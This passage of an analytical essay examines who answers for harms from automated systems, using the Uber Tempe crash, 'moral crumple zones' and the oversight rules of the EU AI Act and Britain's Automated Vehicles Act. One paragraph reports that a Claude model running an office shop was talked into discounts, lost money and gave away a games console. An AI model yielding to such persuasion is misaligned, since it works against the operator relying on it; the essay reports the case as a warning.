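Uber could have predicted such lapses and had the means to detect them. Until the autumn of 2017 it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. Then, partly to run more cars, it gave both tasks to the driver and added a tablet to make the recording easier. A second person might have seen Herzberg, and would probably have discouraged the driver from watching television.

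A camera filmed every driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after a complaint. They still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Nine lost their jobs and nine had more training. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

Regular checks would not have taken long. In Tempe, 16 supervisors looked after 254 drivers, or about 16 each. Watching ten minutes of video per driver would have taken each supervisor less than three hours a week. If Vasquez usually behaved as she did that night, ten minutes chosen at random would very likely have revealed it. Uber also had no safety department, and its head of operations had a safety manager's duties as well as running the tests.

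Arizona knew even less. A 2015 executive order let companies test automated cars without applying for permission, as long as someone could direct the car if necessary. An order issued 17 days before the crash required a written statement from companies that tested empty cars, but not from those with a driver on board. The federal government invited companies to submit a safety report but did not require one. Eight days after Herzberg's death, the governor ordered the suspension of Uber's permission to test. The state had been able to stop the tests all along, but it had not asked for the information it needed to decide when to do so.

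Once Vasquez, the driver, looked down, nobody else could answer yes to all four questions about a pedestrian in the road. Uber had removed the second person from the car and disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, its own software delayed braking, and no supervisor was watching live. Each choice was defensible on its own, but they all relied on the driver, and Uber did little to check that it could rely on her.

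### Who answered for the death

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed to the crash because it assessed risks poorly, oversaw its drivers ineffectively and lacked measures against complacency. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. A brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a path to the spot, although signs there directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

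Of these people and organisations, only Vasquez faced a criminal charge. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. According to NHPR, the prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Uber had also made her responsible for the tablet when it removed her colleague, but the tablet required nothing from her in the last 19 minutes.

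Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county, decided whether the company was criminally liable, because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. She wrote it more than eight months before the board adopted its report, so she did not have the board's final conclusions about the company.

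The difference between the causes the board found and the charges prosecutors brought does not prove that the outcome was unjust. The board investigates to prevent future accidents and, under its own rules, does not assign blame. A criminal court must find that a particular defendant committed a particular crime, which is harder to show for poor management than for a driver who was not watching the road. But without published reasons, nobody outside Polk's office can tell whether the evidence against Uber was weak or the law had no suitable offence.

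### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system failure over which they had little control. This protects the technology's reputation and harms the operator.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged filters that started the trouble, and had kept the reactor running.

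Elish does not think this happens in every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The press blamed the computer, not the technicians. Elish suggests this was because the technicians could not have known about the fault and investigators had already spent months on it when the story became public. Moral crumple zones are more likely when an accident is immediately famous and an operator seems to have been able to do something.

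Tempe had both features. Elish recounts that within days, news coverage shifted to the driver and the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault. But Vasquez only partly fits the definition. She had little control over the software, the Volvo's brakes or the staffing, but a good deal of control over where she looked. It was fair to hold her responsible for that, but not for the whole death. When nobody else has to account for their part in court, she appears to be responsible for all of it.

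The concept is a useful warning, but it does not settle any particular case. Elish studies how the public assigns blame, mostly in America, not what liability law requires. She also chose accidents that illustrate the idea, so they can't show how common the problem is. Someone who calls an operator a moral crumple zone still has to show, with something like the four questions, how little that operator could do.

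### When everyone contributed

When many people contribute to a harm, it can seem that no one is answerable for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this "problem of many hands" in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability for computers. One of her examples was the Therac-25. So many programmers and executives had worked on the machine that it was hard to tell what the few who mattered most were responsible for.

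Several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm, as two lifeguards are if they both ignore a drowning swimmer. Part of the difficulty is the assumption that one person's responsibility reduces everyone else's. In Tempe, either an attentive driver or the Volvo's own brakes would probably have prevented the death, and a second employee might have. Those who could have provided one of these safeguards are not excused because others could have provided another.

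The problem is harder when no single actor could have prevented the harm. For example, many hospitals' agents might each order a little extra saline and together cause a shortage, even though each hospital may control its own orders well. The fair question is then who should have given someone the job of monitoring total orders and the authority to limit them.

The simplest proposed remedy for the problem of many hands is to name one accountable person. That person then has a strong reason to look for gaps between other people's jobs, and victims know whom to ask. In the UN talks on weapons, the draft requirement for a responsible chain of command has a similar aim.

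Naming someone as responsible does not, however, give them the ability to control the system. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, no matter how much of the flying a computer does. Elish contrasts such rules with the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and two of the pilots moved their control sticks in opposite directions. Neither could feel through the stick what the other was doing, and holding one pilot accountable would not have changed that design. A named person needs the power to stop the work and should not have a competing interest in continuing it. After the Tempe crash, Uber set up a safety department separate from the teams that developed and tested the cars, and let any employee request a halt to testing.

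Another remedy is shared liability, in which several parties may have to pay for the same harm. This helps victims, particularly if they can claim the full amount from any party that has the money, which can then recover the other parties' shares. But dividing the cost can weaken each party's reason to prevent the harm. Suppose a safeguard costs £50,000 and removes a 1 per cent chance of a £10 million loss. It prevents an average loss of £100,000, so a company that bears the whole loss will buy it. A company that expects to bear 30 per cent of the loss saves only £30,000 on average and will not. Liability also comes too late to help anyone who has died, and the public may not learn what went wrong if the case is settled privately.

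The third option is to assign duties in advance, so each party knows what it has to do and others can check before anyone is hurt. After Tempe, the NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers and have experts review the plan before granting a permit. Under Pennsylvania's guidance, which the crash influenced, tests above 25 mph should have either a second person or enhanced driver training. Uber's changes included a second employee and a camera that, when the driver looks away for several seconds, sounds a chime and sends the supervisor a report.

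Duties can fail too. Uber clearly banned phone use, but drivers broke the rule because hardly anyone checked. A badly chosen duty may also do harm. California makes companies report how often their automation disengages, and the board cites critics who fear that a developer could improve its figures by letting the car continue when it should hand over control. Duties written in advance also miss situations that their writers did not foresee.

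Assigned duties are still the best foundation, because they are the only one of these remedies that specifies who should do what before an accident. A named person with real power can then look for hazards that fall between the duties, and liability can compensate victims when both fail. Naming someone without giving them power should be avoided, because it sets that person up as a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures they had little control over.

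### How the EU divides oversight

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, assigns different duties to providers and deployers. Most of its requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The deployer, which uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

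This division assigns responsibility for most of the four questions. The provider supplies information and a means of acting, and the deployer supplies permission, but neither is clearly responsible for ensuring enough time. Suppose a provider designs hiring software with a clear "override" button and tests it with recruiters who spend five minutes on each applicant. An employer then gives the job to one trained recruiter with full authority, who receives 600 applications in an eight-hour day, or one every 48 seconds. At five minutes each, the work would take 50 hours and require more than six recruiters. Even if "support" includes enough colleagues, the employer may not know how long a proper review takes, and the provider may not know how many applications arrive.

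AI agents widen this gap. In *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue that the Act assumes a system's risks are stable and the people around it have clearly separate roles. Several companies may share control of an agent, and each knows things that the others need. The Act relies on providers to disclose information, which the three authors consider inadequate when responsibility is so fragmented. They add that many agents are not high-risk under the Act. The agent that ordered gloves for the ward probably would not be high-risk, so neither oversight duty would apply to it.

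An agent's behaviour can change with its surroundings. In one experiment, Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office shop. The first version lost money, partly because employees talked it into giving discounts. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The provider's experience at its own site was a poor guide to what would happen at the customer's. These losses were trivial, and a shop is very different from a hospital, but the same could happen with a more important task.

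The oversight duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in June 2026 the Council of the EU approved an amendment that postponed them. Gardhouse and colleagues give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The Act excludes military systems and leaves most requirements for automated cars to separate vehicle legislation.

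### How Britain divides responsibility for a car

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers a much narrower subject and can therefore be more specific. It applies to cars that the government has authorised as self-driving, and separates three roles:

| Role | Main responsibility |
|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer | Making sure that the car continues to drive safely and legally by itself |
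| Licensed operator, for journeys with nobody ready to drive | Detecting and dealing with problems during the journey |
| User-in-charge, a person in the car who could drive but is not driving | Being fit to drive, taking over when the car properly asks, and matters such as insurance |

Under British law, the user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while it is driving itself. If it runs a red light, the authorities can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. The company must also nominate an individual who is responsible for the safety information it provides, and withholding or falsifying that information can be a crime. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer compensates victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

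The Act also avoids the half-watching role that Vasquez had. A car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely without anyone monitoring it, ready to intervene immediately. The person inside is therefore either a driver, with a driver's duties, or a user-in-charge, who isn't expected to watch the road. But a safety driver in a test car still counts as a driver, so the immunity would not have protected Vasquez if the Tempe crash had happened in Britain under this Act. Cases like hers still depend on how well the company organises the driver's work.

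Most of this system is not yet in operation. In June 2025 the government set the second half of 2027 as its target for full implementation, with small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. Much also depends on detailed rules, especially how long the user-in-charge has to take over after the car requests it, because the immunity ends when that time runs out. If the limit were ten seconds, a driver who needed 26, like the slowest in the research on takeovers, would become responsible for the car's driving 16 seconds before being able to drive it. Regulators could base the limit on the slowest drivers instead of the average driver. The Act also requires the car to cope safely if nobody takes over, which protects a sleeping passenger and pedestrians better than any rule about blame.
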